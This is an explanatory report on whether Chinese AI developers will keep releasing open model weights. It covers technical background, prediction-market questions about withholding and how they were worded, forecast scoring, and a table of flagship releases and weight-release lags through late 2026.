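# Will Chinese AI developers stop releasing their best model weights? Forecasts, warning signs and the record since DeepSeek-R1

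## Open weights and the Chinese developers who publish them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned during training. Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open-weight language models since January 2025, when the Hangzhou laboratory DeepSeek released R1. For almost as long, analysts and forecasters have predicted that these companies would soon stop releasing the weights of their best models.

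### What a developer gives away

A language model produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares the model's weights to dials. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the predictions are good. Their final settings hold much of what the model has learned, so anyone who has the file of settings has the model.

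American laboratories generally keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. Customers reach these hosted-only models through the developer's app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send in text and get answers back for a fee. The developer can raise the price, refuse a customer or retire the model. With an open-weight model, customers can run a copy on their own machines or rent one from any cloud company that hosts it. They can also retrain it, and they don't have to send their data to the developer. Many developers publish a model's weights and also sell access to it.

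Company announcements and news reports often say "open source" when a developer has released only the model's weights. By many definitions, a fully open release also includes the training data and training code. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues note in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that few developers go that far.

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. A developer can take down its download page, but existing copies keep working, and so do the modified versions that people have passed on. Alibaba's Qwen weights alone had served as the base for more than 200,000 other models by mid-2026. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) contrasts weights with advanced chips, which governments can license and trace to an end user. Weights can be copied freely and leave no such trail, so any control has to come before release. If a developer stopped publishing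 weights, the decision would therefore affect only its unreleased models. R1 will stay available whatever DeepSeek or the Chinese government decides, but it falls further behind the frontier (the level of the best models anywhere) with each new generation, so users who want to keep up need the next release.

### Size and training compute

Weights are also called parameters, and a model's size usually means how many it has. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, has 671 billion. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes of memory, so someone who can download a model this large may not have the hardware to run it.

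Most large Chinese models have a second size as well, because they use a design called mixture-of-experts. Parts of the network consist of many small sub-networks, the experts, and only a few of them work on any given token (a word or a fragment of one). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out how the choice works:

1. A layer receives the token as a list of numbers, *u*, and compares it with a learned list *e* for each expert. The score of expert *i* is sigmoid(*u* · *e*ᵢ), a number between 0 and 1.
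2. The layer picks the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. It divides each chosen score by the sum of the chosen scores and adds up the experts' outputs in those proportions, together with the output of "shared" experts that process every token.

Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. V3 has 37 billion of them, about 5.5% of its total. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a host needs, while the number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes, and therefore the cost of serving users.

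Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that went into making the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The research group Epoch AI, in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, gives a common rule of thumb for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token: two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses different formulas and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴, which is close enough for most purposes.

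That was little by American standards. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, lists 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, both from 2025, a difference of about 33 times. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's full training at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour and excluding earlier research and test runs. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of around $200 million for a frontier open-weight model in 2026. The two figures may not cover the same things, but the models whose weights developers give away clearly cost more to make than they did two years ago.

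### The developers at the start of 2025

This section focuses mainly on nine companies, whose release practices differed widely in January 2025. DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer founded and funded, had published the weights of its main models, including V2 in May 2024 and V3 that December. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also promised to continue, telling a Chinese interviewer in July 2024, "We will not change to closed source." ChinaTalk published the interview in English as *Deepseek*.

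Four other developers published some models and withheld others. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, published Qwen models in many sizes but offered its largest line, Qwen-Max, only as a hosted service. Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spin-off since renamed Z.ai, published small versions of its GLM models and withheld the largest. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, published one very large model, Hunyuan-Large, in November 2024 but kept other Hunyuan models hosted-only. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, published its first large open-weight models only days before R1 came out.

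The remaining companies published few or no open weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, ran its Kimi chatbot on hosted-only models. ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, did the same with Doubao, then the most popular chatbot in China with 78.6 million monthly users. Baidu, the search company, kept its Ernie models closed, and its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that no other approach was viable, according to Silicon UK's *Baidu Shifts Ernie AI Model To Open Source*. Meituan, a food-delivery company, was not yet known for language models and released its open-weight LongCat models later in the year.

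So only one Chinese company had an established practice of publishing its flagship, the most capable general-purpose model that a developer offers the public. This matters for forecasts because, for most of these developers, closing their best models would mean returning to a recent practice.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the first predictions of a stop

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company developed it from V3. A first version, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then started again with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning and applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Next, it trained the model on examples of both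 reasoning and ordinary writing, then used a final round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

R1 stood out because it combined strong performance with permissive terms. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) rated the model on a par with o1, OpenAI's hosted-only reasoning model, in mathematics, code and reasoning tasks. It published the weights under the MIT License, one of the most permissive in use, and allowed others to train their own models on R1's answers. It also released six smaller models that it had trained this way. The weights came out at the same time as the hosted service, according to the company's Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of value of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek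 later reported a training cost of $294,000 for R1, which covers only the training on top of V3 but is still quoted as the cost of the whole model.

R1's success made people expect the end of open releases partly because leading developers are thought to have more to lose by publishing their models. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in a March 2024 interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues that a company with a leading model would very probably be irrational to open it, and that opening was a move for laggards who wanted to stir things up. On that view, R1 weakened DeepSeek's reason for open releases by bringing the company closer to the frontier. OpenAI and the French company Mistral had also set a precedent by starting open and then closing, as Liang's interviewer had pointed out.

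The other part is political, because DeepSeek had worked with little or no direct state support and was suddenly a national asset. Premier Li Qiang had invited Liang to a government symposium after V3 drew attention, and reports followed that some DeepSeek executives faced travel restrictions. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no imminent policy change, but thought a serious accident or security threat could lead Beijing to restrict open weights quickly.

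R1's immediate effect was to push other Chinese developers towards openness. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would open its next Ernie models from 30 June, and it did. Moonshot also changed course and published its large K2 model in July. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told The Wire China (2025) that companies in China find it safer to follow a path once a leader has taken it. If he is right, they could presumably also follow DeepSeek if it stopped releasing its weights. Yang gave a more commercial reason in August 2025. He said that opening K2 did not improve the underlying model, but helped Moonshot find customers who would build specialised products on it.

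### Two routes to a stop, and the pressures against one

Chinese developers could stop releasing their best weights by either of two routes. On the company route, a developer decides that it will earn more by keeping its weights private. Once weights are public, any cloud company can sell access to the model, and customers who run it themselves may pay the developer nothing. If the model is available only through the developer's own service, the developer is the only seller. On the state route, the government forbids release or requires permission for it, for the sake of security or bargaining power. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an essay from a Washington think tank, observes that open weights put powerful capabilities beyond Beijing's control, and by October 2026 the government had gone as far as drafting export controls. The company route would probably show up one developer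 at a time, and any of them could reverse course with its next model, as Baidu did when it went from closed to open. A state ban could bind every developer at once, but Kotasthane and colleagues think it becomes practical only when the market has shrunk to a handful of firms, because Beijing can't coordinate seven hundred companies the way it can five.

Chinese developers have several reasons to keep publishing their weights. Brookings credits free downloads with letting Chinese models catch up in worldwide use while still trailing the best American ones in ability. Liang argued that openness also helps a company attract engineers, who take pride in seeing others build on their work. Developers can also still make sales after publishing. Liang told investors in July 2026 that business customers were DeepSeek's largest source of revenue, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* infers that they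 must be paying for the API, because the licence lets them run the models on their own machines for free.

The shortage of chips is a more disputed reason for publishing weights. US export controls have limited Chinese access to advanced chips since 2022, and a company that cannot serve all its users benefits if other hosts serve some of them. Moonshot, for example, had to stop taking new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after launching Kimi K3, whose weights it had promised to publish. Chan, by then at Brookings, told Krywko that publishing in effect lets a developer use computing capacity that others have built. Kotasthane and colleagues call the idea that scarcity drives open release a myth. They point out that Alibaba has more computing capacity than any other Chinese developer and publishes the most, and that Meta published its Llama models without facing export controls.

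Their examples show that a company can have good reasons to publish without being short of chips. They are weaker evidence about Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have no large cloud business. The two positions are also closer than the word "myth" suggests, since Chan does not treat scarcity as the whole explanation, and Kotasthane and colleagues allow it a secondary role. If Chinese chips become plentiful, the smaller developers will lose one of their reasons to publish, but Alibaba's reasons would hardly change because they have more to do with selling cloud services.

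## Defining withholding, and how prediction markets have worded the question

Whether a forecast that Chinese developers will stop releasing their best models comes true can depend on how its terms are defined. Prediction markets show this because anyone who opens a question has to write down in advance what would settle it. Traders buy and sell shares that pay out only if a given answer proves right. If a YES share pays $1, a price of 83 cents implies an 83% chance of YES. The rules for settling a question are called its resolution criteria, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes as the small print. Its example is a question on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power. The rules covered a leader "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which a very literal reader might apply to a leader stuck in a lift for half an hour.

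Withholding means offering a flagship model to users without publishing its weights within a stated period. That definition is too loose to settle a bet, so a question-writer has to make several more choices. The models that Chinese developers released in the summer of 2026 show how each choice can change the answer.

### What a question-writer has to decide

A question about withholding could have had opposite answers on the same day, depending on whether it covered DeepSeek alone or Chinese developers in general. DeepSeek published the weights of its main models throughout 2025. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Alibaba offered its Max models only as hosted services until August 2026. A question asked in early 2025 about whether any major Chinese developer would withhold its flagship model's weights could therefore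 have resolved YES almost at once.

The odds also depend on how many developers a question covers. If each of nine developers had an independent 10% chance of withholding its next flagship, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. The true figure would differ because developers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Still, a forecast of 10% for one company may be consistent with a forecast of 61% for the industry.

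The question writer also has to choose between the best model a developer has and the best one it offers the public. Developers usually have a newer model in the laboratory than the one they sell, so if internal models count, every developer is withholding something nearly all the time, and outsiders can't check. The best model offered to the public is a fairer test, as long as the rules exclude its smaller versions. Manifold's *When will Grok 3 weights become publicly available?*, a question about the American company xAI, counts any model branded Grok 3, including Grok-3-mini. xAI could therefore settle the question by publishing a small version and keeping the large one closed. The question is more precise about "publicly available", which means that anyone can download the full weights. Requiring a free account or a click-through licence is acceptable, but offering access only through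 an API is not.

Some developers launch a model on their own service first and publish the weights later, so whether a model counts as withheld can depend on how long a grace period the definition allows. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). The model's download page on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed a countdown to 27 July, and the software developer Simon Willison reported that the weights came out that day (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). The 11-day delay counts as withholding under a definition with no grace period, but not under one that allows two weeks.

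Willison described another such gap in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026), written when DeepSeek had released an updated V4 Pro only through its API. He could not confirm that the company planned to publish the weights, but thought it likely given its record. He later added that the weights were out, so anyone who had settled a question on the first version of his post would have got it wrong.

A grace period as long as three months may give competitors time to match a model before its weights are published. Z.ai followed K3 with GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 29 days after K3's launch, and both models score 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. It therefore makes sense to record the release lag, the number of days between a model's public launch and the publication of its weights, alongside the yes-or-no answer. The question writer must also define what counts as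 the launch. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a Shanghai conference in July, but customers could first use it, through the API, on 2 August.

Licences also complicate the question of what counts as a release. Anyone can download K3, but companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially if their revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot with calling the model "open weight" and never "open source". K3 would count under a question that requires downloadable weights, but not under one that requires an unrestricted licence. Seven providers were already offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter when Willison wrote.

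Market creators have mostly taken the broader view of licences. In a Manifold market on whether the AI researcher Yann LeCun was right about open-source AI, the creator said that models with proprietary but widely available licences, such as Meta's Llama, would probably count. Manifold's *What organization will have the top OPEN model on the Text leaderboard* has a simpler fallback rule, which treats any licence the leaderboard does not label "Proprietary" as open. In October 2025, traders in that market gave Alibaba a 42% chance of having the top open model, and DeepSeek and Moonshot 15% each.

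None of these rules covers a partial release like that of Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba published the model's weights within a week of launch, but the downloadable version handles only text. The hosted version also accepts images and video, and only it can take in up to a million tokens at once. The weights carry a custom licence with conditions for large businesses. If the question-writer required every feature of the hosted service, Alibaba withheld part of its flagship. Otherwise, it published the flagship promptly.

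Finally, the developer may release nothing before the deadline. Suppose traders think a model has a 90% chance of appearing by then, and a 92% chance of having its weights published if it does. If the rules treat no release as NO, the right price for "the model will be open" is 0.90 × 0.92, or about 83%. If the rules cancel the question when nothing appears, the right price is 92%. A reader who sees 83% but doesn't know the rules can't tell how much of the missing 17% is doubt about openness and how much is doubt about the schedule.

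The most useful definition for comparing developers over time counts a flagship model as withheld if its developer does not publish the weights within 90 days of the public first being able to use the model. Weights count as published if anyone can download them, whatever the licence allows. Missing features and licence limits are recorded separately, because a single yes or no would hide them. A developer that launches no new flagship has neither published nor withheld one. By these rules, K3, Qwen3.8-Max and the August version of V4 Pro are open, while Alibaba withheld its earlier Max models.

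### Mowshowitz's market on DeepSeek

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the most detailed attempt to turn the prediction into a bet. In March 2025 he opened a market titled *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?* on Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency called mana. He based it on the policy analyst Dean Ball's forecast that DeepSeek's open frontier releases would last "12 months, max."

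The market was to run until 23 March 2027. Mowshowitz looked only at models that were clearly DeepSeek's best public model at release, and gave the company three months to publish the weights. He set different quality tests for YES and NO:

| What DeepSeek does with a new best public model | How the market settles |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights within three months, and the model is plausibly at the frontier or substantially better than earlier open models | YES |
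| Publishes the weights within three months, but the model is neither | It stays open |
| Does not publish the weights within three months, whatever the model's quality | NO |
| Nothing that meets either test before the deadline | At a fair market price, in Mowshowitz's judgement |

The tests differ because Ball's forecast was about frontier models. An open release of a mediocre model would be weak evidence against it, but if DeepSeek closed its best model, that would be a change of policy even if the model was unimpressive. The drawback is that DeepSeek could have published every model it made for two years without the question resolving YES, if none was good enough.

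This made the answer depend on model quality, which is harder to judge than whether the weights can be downloaded. On 28 May 2025 DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1, with its weights. One trader suspected that it would count, perhaps after waiting to see whether people thought it advanced the best open performance. Mowshowitz replied that DeepSeek called it a "minor trial upgrade" and that it was too early to tell. Another trader answered that the company's modest wording shouldn't matter. By that trader's figures, open models had been about 10 percentage points behind the best closed models on two difficult tests, and the new R1 had cut the gap to about 2.

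In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, Mowshowitz quoted independent results that were less favorable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions and one of the two tests the trader had in mind, Epoch AI scored R1-0528 at 76%, while DeepSeek's own figure was 81%. Epoch AI's score was 4 points above the original R1 (72%) and 8 points below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (84%). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software tasks, R1-0528 scored 33%, well below Anthropic's Claude 4. One user he quoted declared that "we officially have frontier at home," while another thought Alibaba's open Qwen 3 was still the better model.

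Mowshowitz concluded that R1-0528 was "definitely not at the frontier" and was not the R2 that people were waiting for. The market still settled YES on 13 June 2025, which is consistent with his view because the rules also allowed a YES for a model that substantially improved on earlier open ones. But a gain of 4 points on GPQA, with margins of error of 2 and 3 points, is weak evidence of substantial improvement. The gain on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier was larger, from 53% to 66%. A different judge could reasonably have left the market open.

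The market's wording also had three faults that would have mattered even without the disagreement about R1-0528. One was that YES was easy to misread. After quoting Ball, Mowshowitz asked, "Is he correct?", so a reader would naturally take YES to mean that Ball was right. Under the rules, YES meant that DeepSeek had kept publishing, which Ball expected it to stop doing. Counting the YES result as a success for Ball would therefore reverse its meaning.

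The market's dates were also wrong. Ball allowed DeepSeek up to 12 months of further open releases, but Mowshowitz's window covered 24. Mowshowitz acknowledged an "off by one" error in the comments. The error is probably in the start date, because a forecast of "12 months, max" allows an open release in month two. R1-0528, the release that settled the market, came out about nine weeks after the start date, when Ball's forecast still allowed open releases. His forecast can be tested only against what DeepSeek did after March 2026.

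The market also settled at the first qualifying release, which makes it a poor guide to whether a policy will last. Suppose DeepSeek has a 90% chance of publishing each new flagship, independently of its other decisions. The chance that it publishes all of the next five is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. Mowshowitz's market measured something close to the chance of a single release, while Ball's forecast was closer to the chance of a run of them. The timing added to the problem, since an open release could settle the market in days but a closed one might take three months to produce a NO.

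Mowshowitz left the result in place and opened a second market with the dates shifted by a year. It is unclear whether that market has settled. If it counts releases from 23 March 2026, the obvious candidate for a YES is DeepSeek V4, whose weights were published under the MIT License on 24 April 2026. In *DeepSeek V4*, Willison (2026) described the model as almost on the frontier and thought its larger version was the biggest open-weight model yet. A YES based on V4 would be a real result against Ball's forecast, because the release falls outside the 12 months.

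One trader commented on the original market that they were sure of a YES unless the Chinese state nationalised DeepSeek, and unsure what would happen if it did. That trader apparently saw little risk that DeepSeek's own business decisions would lead to a NO.

### Questions about R2 and V4

Manifold also had two simpler questions about DeepSeek's openness, listed beside its unrelated market *Did DeepSeek receive unannounced assistance from OpenAI*. On 17 March 2025, traders gave an 83% chance that DeepSeek's next reasoning model would be open, and the same chance that R2 would be. By 27 April, the chance for the next reasoning model had fallen to 72%.

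DeepSeek had released no model named R2 by the time V4 arrived, which made both questions hard to settle. If R1-0528 counted as the "next reasoning model", the first question should have settled YES within weeks. If the creator was waiting for a full successor, the answer had to come from a later model with a different name. It is unclear how either question settled, so any score for them is conditional on an assumed outcome. A later Manifold market, *R2 / V4-Thinking METR 50% time horizon*, dealt with the naming problem in advance. It covered how long a task the model could handle, and it treated a model named V4-thinking as R2. A plain V4 would also count if it was built as a reasoning model.

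A similar dispute over names arose in Manifold's *When will Deepseek V4 be released?*. In case DeepSeek used a different name, the creator had written that V4 would be whatever model succeeded V3, probably the one behind DeepSeek's standard chat service. When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, one trader bet that it qualified, while conceding that it was an incremental update. Another objected that V3.1 had the same design and size as V3, and that if the rule were read so literally, even R1-0528 would count as a new model. The second trader had the better case about what the creator intended, although the first was following the literal wording.

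Far more money went into questions about DeepSeek's launch dates, mostly on Polymarket, where people trade in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, shows 614 traders and a volume of $216,000 for a question on whether DeepSeek would release R2 by 30 April 2025. It shows 216 traders and $167,000 for a question on V4 with the same deadline. NO last traded at 99.9 cents in both, and neither model had appeared in time. V4 had also not appeared by the 21 March 2026 deadline of a later question, for which Struct shows 290 traders and a volume of $59,000.

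None of these markets measures expectations about openness. Their rules required DeepSeek to make the model available to the general public, and an open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join was enough. A hosted-only V4 would have paid out the same way as the open one did. A low price for "V4 by April" therefore reflects doubt about DeepSeek's schedule and is not evidence that traders expected the company to close its models. The rules of Polymarket's *Kimi K3 released by…?* didn't require open weights either. In May 2026 its traders gave K3 an 11% chance of appearing by 30 June, and they were right to doubt it.

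The date markets still show how the wording of rules can decide whether a release counts. Polymarket's rules for R2 excluded intermediate versions such as an R1.5, so R1-0528 would very probably not have counted as the next R model there, though it was enough for a YES in Mowshowitz's market. A later market on V4's exact date, also shown by Struct, excluded preview releases unless DeepSeek positioned them as its new flagship. DeepSeek then launched V4 as two "preview" models. Traders decided that the exception applied, and the last trades put YES at 99.9 cents for a release by 24 April. If the rules had excluded all previews, the launch would not have counted.

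### The shortage of direct questions

Few prediction markets have covered withholding. No live question on Metaculus, Polymarket or Kalshi appears to be about whether a Chinese developer will stop publishing the weights of its flagship model. The closest questions are about related outcomes.

On Metaculus, a forecasting site that collects probabilities instead of bets, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) wrote a question on open-source frontier AI with a separate part for each year. The 2024 part settled NO, the 2025 part settled YES, and Metaculus annulled the 2026 part. A question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's series *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score* was about the best score a DeepSeek model would reach by the end of 2025, and DeepSeek could have scored well with a closed model. In March 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 75% chance that an open model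 would beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by the end of the year. That question requires downloadable weights, but the developer can be from any country, and one open release would settle it even if every other developer had closed its models.

Polymarket has had a question about US government action. Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* reproduces the rules. Legislation, an executive order or an export control would count, even if it took effect after the deadline, but proposed laws, investigations and recommendations would not. The price was 17% on 15 July 2026. The same rules would suit a question about whether Beijing had restricted open weights, with little change. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would not settle that question, but a final rule would.

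### Scoring a price, and how far to trust it

The Brier score is the usual way to grade a forecast once a question has settled. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where YES is 1 and NO is 0, so lower is better. If Manifold's question on the next reasoning model settled YES, the March price of 83% scores (0.83 − 1)², or 0.029, and the April price of 72% scores 0.078. If it settled NO, the scores are 0.689 and 0.518. If Manifold cancelled it, there is no score. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a useful baseline to beat.

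Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose an event really has probability *q* and a forecaster states *p*. The forecaster's average score over many such events is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster can't change it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero when the stated probability equals the real one, and stating a probability that is too high or too low makes the average worse.

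One good score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. By the same formula, someone who gives an 83% chance to events that happen 83% of the time will average 0.141, scoring 0.029 when the event happens and 0.689 when it doesn't. But someone who says 83% about everything could also score 0.029 on a single question. Telling the two apart takes a series of settled questions, and no such series exists for Chinese withholding.

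The prices may also reflect very few people, so a recorded forecast can depend heavily on the day it was copied down. Manifold's *Will DeepSeek release V4 in March 2026?* had 32 traders and a total volume of about 2,700 mana. Around the beginning of March, an automated account bought YES at 80%, citing press reports of an imminent launch. By the middle of the month the price had fallen to about 50% as DeepSeek missed successive rumoured dates. It then jumped to 78%. A bot that bet against the move attributed it to two purchases of 200 mana each and found no news to explain them. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, so less than half of one new user's allowance had apparently caused the jump. On 25 March the price was 10%, and V4 did not launch until late April.

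In a busy market, someone would have made money by correcting a jump like that. Traders in a small play-money market gain only mana, so many won't bother. The most successful of the 25 traders in Mowshowitz's market earned 804 mana. The fall from 83% to 72% in the question on DeepSeek's next reasoning model could therefore reflect a change of opinion among informed people, or just a couple of trades.

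Betting real money makes a market's forecasts more reliable only if people trade. Polymarket's question on an American ban had attracted $262 in total when its price stood at 17%, and the best offers to buy and sell were 5 cents apart. The launch-date markets had hundreds of traders and up to $216,000 in volume, so they deserve more trust, but only about when DeepSeek would launch its models.

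## What Chinese developers released from January 2025 to December 2026

Chinese developers published the weights of most of the flagship models they launched between January 2025 and early December 2026. They did so within 90 days for 21 of the 25 launches counted here. DeepSeek and Moonshot published the weights of all their flagships. Alibaba first released the weights of a top-tier model in August 2026, but offered the next one, Qwen4-Max, only as a hosted service when it launched on 16 November.

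### The flagships and their dates

An updated model counts separately if its developer released it as a new version, even if the name barely changed. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro kept its name from the preview in April 2026 to the official version in August, but its score on DeepSWE, a test of AI coding agents, rose from 12.8 to 62.7, according to *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026). If DeepSeek had published only the preview, people could still have downloaded a model called V4 Pro, but it would have been much weaker than the one DeepSeek was selling.

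The launch date is the first day the general public could use the model, so conference demonstrations and limited previews don't count. A dash in the lag column means either that the weights weren't released or that their exact release date is uncertain.

| Developer | Flagship | Launch | Weights | Lag (days) | Total parameters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 20 Jan 2025 | 0 | 671 billion | Open |
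| DeepSeek | R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 0 | 671 billion | Open |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 | – | 671 billion | Open |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | Dec 2025 | – | 671 billion | Open |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (preview) | 24 Apr 2026 | 24 Apr 2026 | 0 | 1.6 trillion | Open |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (official) | 13 Aug 2026 | 13 Aug 2026 | 0 | 1.7 trillion | Open |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 10 Sept 2026 | 10 Sept 2026 | 0 | 552 billion | Open |
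| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash (update) | 17 Oct 2026 | By early Dec 2026 | – | 552 billion | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | July 2025 | – | 1 trillion | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 6 Nov 2025 | 0 | 1 trillion | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 27 Jan 2026 | 0 | 1 trillion | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 0 | 1.1 trillion | Open |
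| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 | 2.8 trillion | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 Oct 2026 | 4 Nov 2026 | 12 | 2.8 trillion | Open |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Sept 2025 | None | – | Over 1 trillion | Hosted-only |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Max (preview) | Spring 2026 | None | – | Undisclosed | Hosted-only |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 2 Aug 2026 | 13 Aug 2026 | 11 | 2.4 trillion | Open |
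| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 Nov 2026 | None so far | – | 2.4 trillion | Hosted-only so far |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | July 2025 | – | 355 billion | Open |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | By Apr 2026 | By Apr 2026 | – | 754 billion | Open |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 0 | About 750 billion | Open |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug 2026 | 28 Aug 2026 | 14 | About 750 billion | Open |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-01 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 | – | 456 billion | Open |
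| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | 6 July 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 0 | 1.6 trillion | Open |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | 16 Mar 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 106 | Up to 424 billion | Open, but late |

ByteDance and Tencent have no rows because neither has a flagship launch in this period with both a firm date and a clear outcome.

### Working out a lag: Kimi K3

The lag is the difference between two dates, which can be hard to pin down. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI chips and models, found that Moonshot's blog index and its launch message on X both date K3 to 16 July 2026. People could use the model in Moonshot's app and through its API from that day. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) also gives 16 July. Krywko gives 17 July, but the developer's own date is safer. Time zones don't easily explain the difference, since New York is 12 hours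 behind Beijing in summer and an American date should be the same or earlier.

The release date of the weights is clearer. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported on 28 July that Moonshot had posted them on Hugging Face the day before, with a technical report. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) gives the day as Monday, which was 27 July. The weights therefore came 11 days after 16 July, or 10 days after Krywko's date.

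For K3.1 Pro, mixing time zones changes the number of days between the launch and the release of the weights. Moonshot AI made the model available at once and promised the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the launch on 23 October. On the Chinese site ITHome, 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put the launch on 24 October and the weights on 5 November. That article appeared at 8 a.m. in Beijing, when it was still 4 November in the United States. Both pairs of dates give 12 days, but taking the launch date from an American report and the weights date from a Chinese one would give 13.

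### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek released the weights of all eight of its flagship models, and did so on launch day in every case where both dates are known. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) also lists smaller updates that don't have rows in the table, such as V3-0324 in March 2025 and V3.1-Terminus in September 2025.

DeepSeek's flagship in the autumn of 2026 is harder to identify. V4.1 Flash has about a third as many parameters as V4 Pro. DeepSeek (2026) introduced it as the smallest model in a new family but rated it above V4 Pro in performance, cost and speed. The company planned to withdraw V4 Pro from its API on 14 September and send those requests to V4.1 Flash until a V4.1 Pro was ready, but it kept V4 Pro running after customers objected.

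DeepSeek's own scores suggest that those customers were partly right. V4.1 Flash did better than V4 Pro on DeepSWE (74.2 against 62.7) and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line (90.6 against 87.9). V4 Pro did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields (42.7 against 36.8), but the October update of V4.1 Flash raised its score to 42.6. DeepSeek published all of these models, so the choice of flagship doesn't affect its record, though it would have mattered a great deal if the company had published only Flash.

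Moonshot's six flagships are also all open, but the company began delaying the weights with K3. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026) and *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) describe models that were open from the first day. Moonshot sold access to K3 and K3.1 Pro for 11 or 12 days before releasing their weights.

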